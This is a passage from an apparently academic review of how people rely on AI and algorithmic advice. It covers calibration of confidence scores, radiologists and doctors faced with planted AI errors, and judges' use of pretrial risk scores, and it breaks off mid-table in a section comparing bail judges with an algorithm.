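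Li and Steyvers explain this learning with a model in which each person has two changing quantities. Baseline trust is how likely she thinks the system is to be right when it reports 50% confidence. Sensitivity is how much her belief changes as the reported confidence changes. As in the earlier formulas, everything is in log-odds:

believed log-odds that the system is right = baseline trust + sensitivity × log-odds of its reported confidence

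After each trial she compares what happened with what she expected:

prediction error = outcome (1 if the system was right, 0 if wrong) − believed probability

new baseline trust = old baseline trust + learning rate × prediction error

new sensitivity = old sensitivity + learning rate × prediction error × log-odds of the reported confidence

On average, participants began with a baseline trust of 0.60, so they expected a system with 50% confidence to be right about 65% of the time. Their average sensitivity was 0.69. When a participant with these average values sees 90% confidence, she believes the system has an 89% chance of being right. If it is wrong, her prediction error is −0.89. With a learning rate of 0.2 for both quantities, her baseline trust falls to 0.42 and her sensitivity to 0.30. The next time she sees 90% confidence, she will put the system's chance of being right at 75%.

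The model lets the learning rates differ between baseline trust and sensitivity, and between trials where the system was right and trials where it was wrong. It predicted 75% of participants' judgements. In the overconfident group, baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9, and sensitivity rose to nearly 3. With those values, a person doubts any answer with less than about 66% confidence. The best cut-off was 75%, so these participants had corrected most, but not all, of the overconfidence.

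The reversed pattern was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers classed people as non-learners if they were right on at most 60% of the last 20 trials. In the reversed group, 44% were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Both learners and non-learners started by assuming that higher confidence meant higher accuracy. The learners' sensitivity eventually fell to −2.15, meaning they treated high confidence as a warning. The non-learners' sensitivity ended at about zero. They had stopped believing the confidence but had not learned that higher confidence meant lower accuracy.

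These were favourable conditions for learning. Participants saw the right answer within seconds, whereas a radiologist may wait months to learn whether a suspicious shadow was a tumour, and may never learn about many of the scans she cleared. The system's confidence was also far more informative than that of most systems. But the task was harder than real work in one respect, because participants had no evidence of their own. A radiologist can sometimes see from the scan that a confident recommendation is wrong. This would teach her something about the system without outside feedback, though only through errors she could detect herself.

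### Whether the score should be calibrated

Some researchers have argued that a score should offset people's tendency to discount advice, fit the user's own confidence, or help users learn to judge their own uncertainty, rather than simply be calibrated. These aims can require different scores.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) argued for exaggerating a system's confidence. According to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), the 2022 study found that people can make more accurate decisions when a system appears more confident than it should be. This could happen if people give the system too little weight. In the earlier example, a person is 70% sure of A, a calibrated system gives B 80%, and B has a 63% chance of being right. If she halves the system's log-odds, she keeps A. If the system displays 94% instead, halving its log-odds brings her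 to the correct 63% for B, and she switches.

The same exaggeration would mislead someone who gives the system its full weight. If she is 90% sure of A and sees 94% for B, she will switch, even though A has a 69% chance of being right. Exaggeration may also stop working as people gain experience. Participants in *Learning to Trust* learned to discount an overconfident system within 50 trials.

Fregosi and colleagues present their results as a warning against exaggerating confidence, but their experiment doesn't test this closely. It reversed the confidence on some puzzles, whereas exaggerating every score keeps the scores in the same order. The city photographs are a closer comparison, and the overconfident system helped people less than the calibrated one there. Whether exaggeration helps probably depends on how much a system's users already discount it.

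Nizri and colleagues tried a more systematic distortion based on prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choice. According to the theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If people treat a stated 90% as though it were 80%, a system should display 90% to convey 80%. The researchers tested this with 150 people deciding whether to cancel outdoor activities because of a rain forecast and 175 deciding whether to approve loans.

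Calibrating the system barely changed how closely people's decisions followed its predictions. Calibrating it and then adjusting its scores for how people perceive them made decisions follow the predictions more closely, though people did not report trusting the system more. The original scores were only about 9 points off on average for rain and 6 for loans, so calibration had little to correct. The researchers measured how closely people followed the system, not whether they decided better. The adjustment therefore increases reliance, which is useful only where people rely on the system too little.

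#### Confidence that fits the user's own

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) that even a calibrated score can mislead a rational person. A score that is right on average over all cases may be wrong for the cases in which the user has a particular level of confidence in her own judgment.

Suppose a radiologist and a system assess 400 scans. She rates her suspicion of cancer as low or high, and the system gives each scan a 40% or 60% chance of cancer. Some scans show old scars that look like tumours to both.

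| Her suspicion | System's score | Scans | Scans with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 100 | 10 |
| Low | 60% | 100 | 75 |
| High | 40% | 100 | 70 |
| High | 60% | 100 | 45 |

The system is perfectly calibrated. Of the 200 scans it scored at 40%, 80 show cancer, and of the 200 it scored at 60%, 120 do. Her suspicion is also informative, since cancer is more common when it is high. To get the most scans right, however, she would have to diagnose cancer when she is suspicious and the score is 40%, but not when she is suspicious and it is 60%. That strategy gets 290 scans right, but no sensible person would discover it, because it means treating a higher score as a reason not to diagnose cancer. If neither a higher score nor higher suspicion ever makes her less likely to diagnose cancer, she can get at most 280 right.

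Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a system's confidence human-aligned if the chance of cancer never falls when the person's confidence and the system's both stay the same or rise. They measure misalignment by the largest such fall. In this example, that is 30 percentage points, from 75% to 45%. They prove that with perfect alignment, some sensible strategy is the best possible one.

One remedy is to calibrate the score separately for each level of the user's confidence, a form of multicalibration. The system would then display 10%, 75%, 70% and 45% for the four rows of the table, and the radiologist could get 290 right by diagnosing cancer whenever the score was above 50%. These scores are calibrated and aligned. But she has to state her own confidence before the system can display its score.

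The first evidence from real users was weak. The researchers reanalysed about 15,000 predictions by 471 people on four tasks. People with the system's help did better than the system alone only at identifying cities, the task with the least misalignment, and only slightly (84.7% against 84.4% on a measure of discrimination). They fell just 0.1 points short of the system at judging incomes, the most misaligned task, but 4.7 points short at dating paintings, the second-best aligned task. The tasks also differ in many ways besides alignment, and the researchers urged caution about their conclusions.

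Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) followed this with an experiment on 703 people, reported in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw a system's calibrated probability of red and could change their guess. The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards participants saw. In the poorly aligned group, they made the visible cards resemble the system's probability more than the true mix in the pile. Of two other groups, one saw a random selection and the other saw a selection biased away from the system's probability.

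The largest alignment error was 20 points in the poorly aligned group, and 6 and 10 points in the other two. Compared with the poorly aligned group, participants in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to correct a first guess that was not the more common colour in the pile, and 1 or 2 points less likely to keep one that was.

Overlapping evidence, rather than misaligned confidence, may be the main reason for the 15-point difference. By making the visible cards resemble the system's probability, the researchers also gave participants the same errors as the system. A participant whose cards misled her would often find that the system agreed with her, so she had no reason to reconsider. Better confidence scores can only partly solve this problem.

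A fourth group provides a cleaner test, because its cards were chosen in the same way as the poorly aligned group's but the researchers had adjusted the system's probabilities by multicalibration. This reduced the largest alignment error from 20 points to 12. Participants corrected poor guesses and kept good ones about 2 points more often than the poorly aligned group, though the evidence that they corrected more poor guesses was weak. Realigning a system's confidence therefore seems to help, but much less than the comparison between the first three groups suggests.

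Alignment may also make a system easier to learn. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) analysed how quickly a learner could find the best strategy from experience. If the learner distinguishes four levels of her own confidence and ten of the system's, she may have to learn the right decision for all 40 combinations. With perfect alignment, she has to learn only four cut-offs, one for each level of her own confidence. For example, when she feels fairly sure that a scan is clear, she needs to know only how high the system's score must be to change her mind.

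The researchers measure the cost of learning by regret, the total benefit lost over a number of decisions compared with someone who knew the best strategy from the start. In the formulas, H is the number of levels of the person's confidence, B the number of levels of the system's, and T the number of decisions:

without alignment, worst-case regret grows at least as fast as √(H × B × T)

with perfect alignment, it can grow no faster than √(H × T × log T)

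The second formula does not depend on the number of levels in the system's confidence, so a finer score does not slow learning. The researchers ran learning algorithms on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that looked for cut-offs learned faster than one that treated every combination separately, except on the badly misaligned income task. The study had no new participants, so it shows how hard the problem is but not how people solve it. It also assumes that the learner always finds out the right answer, whatever she decides.

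#### Confidence that teaches

The studies above evaluate a score by the decisions people make with it. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) instead examined what people learn from a score and can still use without the system. In the study, 300 novices judged the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed a cancerous type. They saw the right answer after each of the first 100 cells, then an AI system's prediction instead of the right answer after each of the next 100. Finally, they judged new cells with neither the system nor feedback.

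The system was about 94% accurate, and the researchers displayed its predictions in three ways. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were below 10% or above 90% for more than four fifths of the cells, and the third saw only a label.

Of the three groups, only the people who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error, measured as the average squared gap between their stated probability and the actual frequency, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, which means the typical gap fell from about 25 percentage points to about 20. Accuracy rose by 3 or 4 points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them.

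At first, participants were about 70% accurate but nearly certain of almost half their answers. The cautious system showed them confidence closer to what their own skill justified, while the recalibrated system showed them confidence that only a far more accurate judge should have. This fits the earlier finding that people's self-confidence drifts towards a system's. Participants learned to be less certain in general, but not which cells deserved more doubt.

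A general reduction in certainty could still lead overconfident people to accept more correct recommendations, but the experiment did not test how participants relied on a system afterwards. It also tested them in the same session, so the improvement may not last.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* points out a trade-off between the exaggerated display and the cautious one. A system that appears more certain may improve the user's immediate decision, while one that appears less certain may improve the user's later judgement. The researchers do not think this justifies secretly misreporting a system's confidence. They recommend that designers keep the calibrated probability available and disclose any altered version. A user who wants to combine the system's evidence with her own also needs the calibrated figure, because otherwise she has to work out how much the designers changed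 it.

### When reliability depends on the answer

A system's accuracy can also vary with the answer it gives. Suppose a system diagnoses each of 100 patients with a fever as having a cold, influenza or dengue, a tropical disease that few of them have.

| System's answer | Times given | Times right | Accuracy of that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 60 | 58 | 97% |
| Influenza | 20 | 17 | 85% |
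| Dengue | 20 | 5 | 25% |

The system is right 80% of the time overall, but a user who applies that figure to every answer will trust a diagnosis of dengue far too much and a diagnosis of a cold slightly too little.

This pattern can arise from class imbalance, in which some answers are much more common in a system's training data than others. A system trained on records from a dengue outbreak may keep diagnosing dengue too often after the outbreak ends. Its confidence scores for dengue may also be too high, because they reflect how common dengue was in those records.

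Base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is, makes it hard for people to correct this error. In the standard example, 10 of 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it. The test detects 8 of the 10 cancers but also gives a false alarm for 99 of the other 990 women. Only 8 of the 107 women with a positive result have cancer, or about 7%. Many people, including doctors, guess close to 80%, which is the share of cancers the test detects.

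*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* tested how the two problems interact. Its 46 participants diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue, first alone and then with a system's advice. Each participant used two versions of the system, one trained on balanced data and one on data with too many dengue cases. The imbalance made people worse at judging when to rely on the system, while with the balanced version their reliance became more appropriate over time. The unbalanced version also reinforced people's neglect of base rates, which the balanced version reduced.

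The study was small, and it measured base-rate neglect indirectly. The researchers inferred neglect from how often participants chose each disease, but a participant might choose dengue often because the symptoms seemed to fit. The researchers also added the analysis of change over time after registering their plans.

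## Overreliance and underreliance in professional work

Most of the experiments described so far tested volunteers, who lost a few cents at most for misjudging an income or a coloured dot. Radiologists, judges and admissions officers are trained, are accountable for their decisions and may work with the same system for years. These differences could make their reliance better calibrated, but studies of professionals seldom measure calibration directly.

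Some studies measure only whether people accept the AI's recommendation. Others check their decisions against a known answer, and a few measure outcomes, such as whether patients died, which depend on many things besides the decision.

### Radiologists and planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how accurately 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

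The last column of the table combines the first two, assuming that the averages apply to those 40 mammograms.

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Right over the 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Wrong AI suggestions affected experienced mammogram readers less than inexperienced ones, but still affected them. However, only five of the readers were very experienced, according to *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* (2023). Inexperienced readers were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was. They were less confident in their own ratings, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias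 when using AI* (2023).

Dratsch and colleagues describe the results as automation bias, but the table also shows signs of underreliance. A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have got 28 of the 40 right, or 70%, better than the two less experienced groups did. On average, an inexperienced radiologist overrode about 6 of the 28 correct suggestions and replaced only 2 or 3 of the 12 wrong ones with the right rating. Very experienced radiologists gained about as many correct ratings by overriding suggestions as they lost.

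The radiologists also had good reason to trust the system at first. If someone starts with no idea of its accuracy and sees it get 10 out of 10 right, they should put its chance of being right next time at about 92%. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated. The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, rather than readings with and without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the errors the radiologists would have made anyway.

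In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans with and without an AI system. On scans where the system marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated them unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the system and 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With so few readers in each group, this is weak evidence that experts are unaffected by the system's errors.

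Wrong suggestions can also make radiologists look less carefully. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI system missed the cancer. Readers looked directly at these cancers less often and for less time, and a reader who never looks at a tumour has no evidence of her own that the system is wrong.

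Skill may not protect readers of medical images from overreliance. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, summarise an older study by Povyakalo and colleagues on computer-aided detection, a forerunner of today's systems. The software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best readers, who had more correct answers to lose.

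Roy and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice made clinicians less accurate whichever label it had. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice.

### Learning or complacency

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed radiologists in a large American hospital system for up to five years after it introduced an AI system. The AI system looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs that kills more than 30% of untreated patients. When it detects a clot, it shows the radiologist an orange alert with the suspicious region highlighted. The data cover 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans, 62,915 of them from after the introduction.

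The study mainly measures acceptance. Radiologists' final diagnoses matched the system's on 96.7% of scans, but in most of those cases both found no clot. When the system flagged a clot, radiologists rejected the flag in about 30% of cases in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. When the system found no clot, they diagnosed one in only 2–3% of cases throughout.

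The fall in overrides could mean that the radiologists had learned which flags to believe, or that they had stopped checking. Suppose 85 of every 100 flags mark real clots and 15 are false. The table shows one way the radiologists might have overridden 30 flags in the first year, and two ways they might have overridden 12 in the second.

| | False flags rejected | Real clots rejected | Right out of 100 |
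|---|---|---|---|
| First year, 30 overrides | 12 | 18 | 79 |
| Second year, 12 overrides, after learning | 12 | 0 | 97 |
| Second year, 12 overrides, after growing complacent | 2 | 10 | 77 |

The override rate falls by the same amount whether accuracy rises by 18 points or drops by 2. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues do not rule out either explanation. They add that hospitals may encourage radiologists to agree with the system to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits.

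The only outcome the study compared was the death rate, which changed little after the system arrived. This result is inconclusive because a fall in overrides from 30% to 12% of flags affects only about 2 scans in every 100. The patients also changed, with emergency departments ordering 56% of the scans before the introduction and 75% afterwards.

Follow-up scans seem to offer a better check, because they might show whether the radiologist or the system was right about the first scan. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan went through the system, 1,375 had another within 30 days. When the radiologist had rejected the system's flag, both found no clot on the second scan in 65% of cases and a clot in 31%. When the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the system didn't flag, both found no clot on the second scan in 54% of cases and a clot in 15%.

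These percentages correspond to only about 26 and 48 patients. The patients who returned were also unusual, because doctors had some reason to scan them again. A clot can form or dissolve between scans, and patients usually receive treatment once a radiologist diagnoses a clot. Even when the radiologist and the system had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one on only 36% of second scans. A clear second scan is therefore weak evidence that the first diagnosis was wrong. Researchers could distinguish learning from complacency by asking independent experts to reread a sample of the flagged scans from each year.

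Radiologists differed widely in how often they rejected the system's flags. In the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected none, while those at the 95th percentile rejected about half. Some of this spread must be chance. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month and the system flagged about 10.7% of scans, so she would have seen about seven flags a year. If she had a 12% chance of rejecting each flag, she would reject none in 41% of years and at least two in 20%.

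Female radiologists rejected 11.6% of flags and male radiologists 18.0%, but years of experience had no clear relation to overrides. The researchers also recorded how often each radiologist inspected an alert by moving the cursor over it. The quarter who inspected alerts least (8% of the time) and the quarter who inspected them most (45%) both agreed with 81% of flags, while the second-highest quarter (26%) agreed with 91%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who inspected least bypassed the system, while those who inspected most vetted it and found reasons to disagree. If so, two radiologists with the same acceptance rate may rely on the system in very different ways.

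### Measuring influence on clinicians

The hospital did not record what radiologists concluded before they saw the system's flags, so nobody can say how many of the accepted flags changed a radiologist's mind. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of influence, meaning how far a system's output changes a clinician's decision and whether the change is for the better. It draws on four studies in which 330 clinicians made more than 15,000 decisions about MRI scans, heart traces, X-rays and endoscopies.

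One measure compares accuracy with and without the system:

effect on accuracy = odds of being right with the system ÷ odds of being right alone

A clinician who is right 80% of the time with the system (odds of 4) and 70% of the time alone (odds of 2.33) would score 1.7. A score below 1 would mean that she was less accurate with the system than alone.

Another measure covers the cases where the clinician's first answer is wrong and the system's is right:

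self-anchoring = odds of keeping the wrong answer ÷ odds of switching to the right one

The ratio divides the odds of wrongly keeping an answer by the odds of correctly switching, with both odds calculated over all decisions. If a clinician makes 100 decisions, wrongly keeps her answer in 12 and correctly switches in 2, the ratio is (12 ÷ 88) ÷ (2 ÷ 98), or about 6.7. The ratio was 6.94 for the clinicians who read MRI scans. By the outcome definition, this is substantial underreliance, even though final decisions across the four studies agreed with the system in as many as 81% of cases.

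The result fits the X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which radiologists gave the system's evidence about a quarter of its full weight. But the ratio, like other outcome measures, does not account for what the clinicians could have known.

### Doctors and flawed advice from language models

A language model can suggest possible diagnoses to a doctor and give fluent reasons even for the wrong ones. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, saw the original recommendations, and the other half saw versions with errors that the researchers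 had planted in three of the six cases.

Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to scored the diagnostic reasoning. Doctors with the original recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If all the loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged 28 points on each. Only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the language model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

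This trial shows that a short course does not fully protect doctors' accuracy from bad advice. Because both groups had access to the language model's advice, the trial can't show whether doctors with the flawed set did worse than they would have done alone, so it doesn't establish that they relied on the model too much. In another trial in Pakistan, described by LUMS, a university in Lahore, 58 doctors averaged 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources. When advice usually helps that much, a doctor can sensibly follow it unless the case gives her enough reason not to, and her accuracy will still fall if researchers put errors in half of it.

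*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline without AI advice. Correct advice made an accurate decision far more likely, while wrong advice lowered accuracy below the baseline.

Doctors may gain too little from a language model that is better than they are. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to a language model and others only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 doctors in the trial, the median score was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. The doctors with access may have rejected good advice, which would be underreliance, or they may never have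 obtained it, since they had to decide what to ask.

Seeing a language model's reasoning doesn't necessarily help doctors catch its mistakes. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians answered once before seeing the model's response, again after seeing it, and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the response was misleading, their answers tended to stay the same or get worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. However, the estimates are extremely imprecise.

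Information about which recommendations are doubtful seems more useful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 trained physicians worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers planted errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the judgement of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues. Only the case-by-case ratings could distinguish doubtful recommendations from the others, and they gave physicians new evidence as well as a reason to be careful.

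### Blame and the decision to accept

Dratsch suggested in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America that people who feel accountable for their decisions will be less prone to automation bias. Evidence from the courts suggests that accountability can also make people more prone to it.

In the United States, many judges see a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. One widely used score, the Public Safety Assessment, adds up points for nine risk factors to predict whether the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Kosuke Imai and colleagues evaluated it in a randomised trial. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports that giving judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions or on defendants' later behaviour.

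The trial measures both decisions and outcomes, but a small average effect has several possible explanations. Judges may have ignored the score, or it may have confirmed what they already thought. It may also have led them to release some defendants and detain others in roughly equal numbers. Only ignoring the score would be a sign of underreliance, and even that may not have made their decisions much worse. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six pretrial instruments, including this one. In pairs where one defendant went on to offend or miss court and the other did not, the instruments gave the first defendant the higher score between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

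Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override them, and there is little evidence about when overrides help. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores but were lenient with young defendants with high scores. The judges used the scores less over time, whereas the radiologists came to accept more of their system's flags.

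A recommendation can change judges' decisions even when it gives them no new information about risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. Court officers scored each defendant's risk from 0 to 24 and could tell the judge by phone whether it was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law began recommending release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk (a score below 14). The scoring method didn't change, and judges could override the recommendation with a reason as short as "flight risk".

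Albright compared the change in decisions about low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. The law increased release without money bail by about 50%. Part of this increase might have come from the scores, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation alone accounted for a rise of 30–40% among defendants just below the cut-off. Release also rose by about 15 percentage points among people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, even though judges had little need of a score to identify them as low risk.

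Albright explains the effect by blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the release looks like a mistake. If she sets bail that the defendant can't pay, nobody ever finds out whether he would have offended. In simplified form, she compares two costs to herself:

cost of setting money bail = chance of detention × cost to her of detaining someone

cost of release = chance of misconduct × blame she would receive for it

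Suppose a judge would receive 2 units of blame for detaining a defendant, and money bail leads to detention half the time. Her expected blame from setting money bail is 1 unit. If the defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct after release, and she would receive 10 units of blame for it, her expected blame from release is 2 units, so she sets money bail. Now suppose the law recommends release, and she can say that she followed it. If this cuts her blame for misconduct to 4 units, her expected blame from release falls to 0.8, and she releases the defendant even though her estimate of the risk is still 20%.

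A judge who ignored a recommendation to detain would take more of the blame if the defendant offended. Albright gives the example of a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill. Critics complained that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

Professionals may accept a recommendation to avoid blame, so their acceptance is poor evidence that they believe it. Blame also complicates the information definition, under which a decision is judged by its payoffs, because a professional's payoffs can differ from the public's. A judge who follows a recommendation to detain someone she thinks is harmless may protect herself from blame while making a worse decision for the public.

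The evidence that blame was the cause is indirect, because Albright observed the judges' decisions and not their reasons. Judges also knew from the law what the legislature wanted, and some may have complied for that reason. The study measures acceptance, so it can't show whether the additional releases were good decisions. That depends on how many people a state is willing to detain to prevent one offence, and a risk score can't determine that number. Before the law, judges released only 32% of defendants without money bail. A recommendation designed to match that practice would have applied to scores below 4 instead of below 14.

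According to Lee and colleagues, an earlier version of Albright's study, from 2019, found that judges set harsher conditions than recommended more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Professionals who are free to override a system can use information it doesn't have, but they can also act on prejudice.

### Two scores for the same applicant

Lee and colleagues tested how much a score influences experts when there is no agreed right answer. At a highly selective American university, they trained two models to predict whether an applicant would be admitted, one on decisions from the previous year and the other on decisions from the previous two years. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions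 officers would see. This let them vary the score without deliberately giving anyone a worse prediction.

When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues conclude that arbitrary differences between models had little influence on decisions, and that the data rule out an effect much above one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted. An increase of one point would be a quarter of that rate, so the experiment does not rule out an effect large enough to matter to applicants. The effect did not grow consistently with the gap between the two scores, which makes a strong influence less likely.

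The experiment measures how decisions respond to the score, not how accurate they are. The officers may have given the score little weight, or used it but ignored small differences, and either could be reasonable. The models had learned from the university's past decisions and used much of the same material that the officers read, so the score could add little to a careful reading of the file. The officers also saw recommendation letters, which the models did not. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, so an officer who disregarded it was not rejecting a recommendation.

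To measure calibration in the field, researchers need cases where they know the system was wrong. Lee and colleagues describe one such study, by De-Arteaga and colleagues, of workers who screen calls to a child welfare hotline. The workers were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the displayed score misstated the risk, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. They could evidently tell some of the wrong scores from the right ones. In another setting, however, Sele and Chugunova found that people monitoring a system's recommendations were less likely to step in when those recommendations were least accurate.

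## What good decision makers do differently

Two professionals can override a system equally often and get very different results. The clearest evidence comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. It estimates that 90% of the judges did worse than a risk algorithm when they overrode it, and that the other 10% did better.

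### Comparing judges with an algorithm

The study covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detention for everyone with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16% of defendants, and release for the rest. Judges could override it for any reason. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. These figures count people who couldn't pay their bail as detained.

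The law in this city lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends. Researchers can therefore evaluate their decisions by the misconduct rate, the share of released defendants who commit misconduct. But a lenient judge releases riskier people, so her rate may be high even if she predicts well.

Suppose an algorithm ranks 100 defendants by risk. The last column of the table shows the misconduct rate if the algorithm releases each row's group and everyone at lower risk.

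| Group | Defendants | Would commit misconduct if released | Algorithm's misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 70 | 7 | 10.0% |
| Middle risk | 20 | 5 | 13.3% |
| Highest risk | 10 | 4 | 16.0% |

One judge releases 90 people, and 12 of them commit misconduct, a rate of 13.3%. Another releases 70, and 8 of them commit misconduct, a rate of 11.4%. The stricter judge has the lower rate but is the worse predictor, because the algorithm could have released 70 people with a rate of only 10%. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

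effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

The lenient judge scores zero and the stricter one scores +1.4 points. Anyone who follows the algorithm's ranking scores zero no matter how many people she releases, so the measure separates skill at prediction from leniency.

The algorithm's misconduct rate is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done. If judges detained 10 of the 70 people the algorithm rated lowest risk, researchers know the outcome for only the other 60. Those 60 may be safer than the 10 if the judges noticed signs of danger that the algorithm missed.

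The way the court assigns cases helps solve this problem. Judges work rotating shifts, and a defendant gets whichever judge is on duty, so judges who cover the same shifts see a similar mix of people. If one of them released every low-scoring defendant, the misconduct rate among those defendants would show what to expect if all the judges did the same. Few judges release everyone, so Angelova and colleagues plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against the judge's release rate, and extended the trend to 100%. They did this for a series of risk-score cut-offs. They estimated that the misconduct rate would have been 13.8% if the court had released everyone the algorithm recommended releasing, and 14.7% if it had released every defendant.

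### How the judges did

Misconduct rates among the people judges released were on average 2.4 percentage points higher than they would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. In the abstract of the 2025 *Review of Economic Studies* version, Angelova and colleagues again report that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

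By a rough calculation, most of the loss came from judges releasing people the algorithm recommended detaining while detaining others it recommended releasing. The judges released 3,142 people against its recommendation, and 29% of them committed misconduct, compared with 14% of those they released in line with it. They also detained 3,784 people whom it recommended releasing. If they had released 3,142 of these people instead of the first group, and 14% had committed misconduct, the overall misconduct rate would have been about 1.5 percentage points lower.

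The differences between judges were not just luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges who appeared 1 point worse than the algorithm in the earlier half were, on average, 0.69 points worse in the later half.

Some of the estimates depend heavily on the method and on the kind of misconduct, as the table shows.

| Analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than random release |
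|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 90% | 69% |
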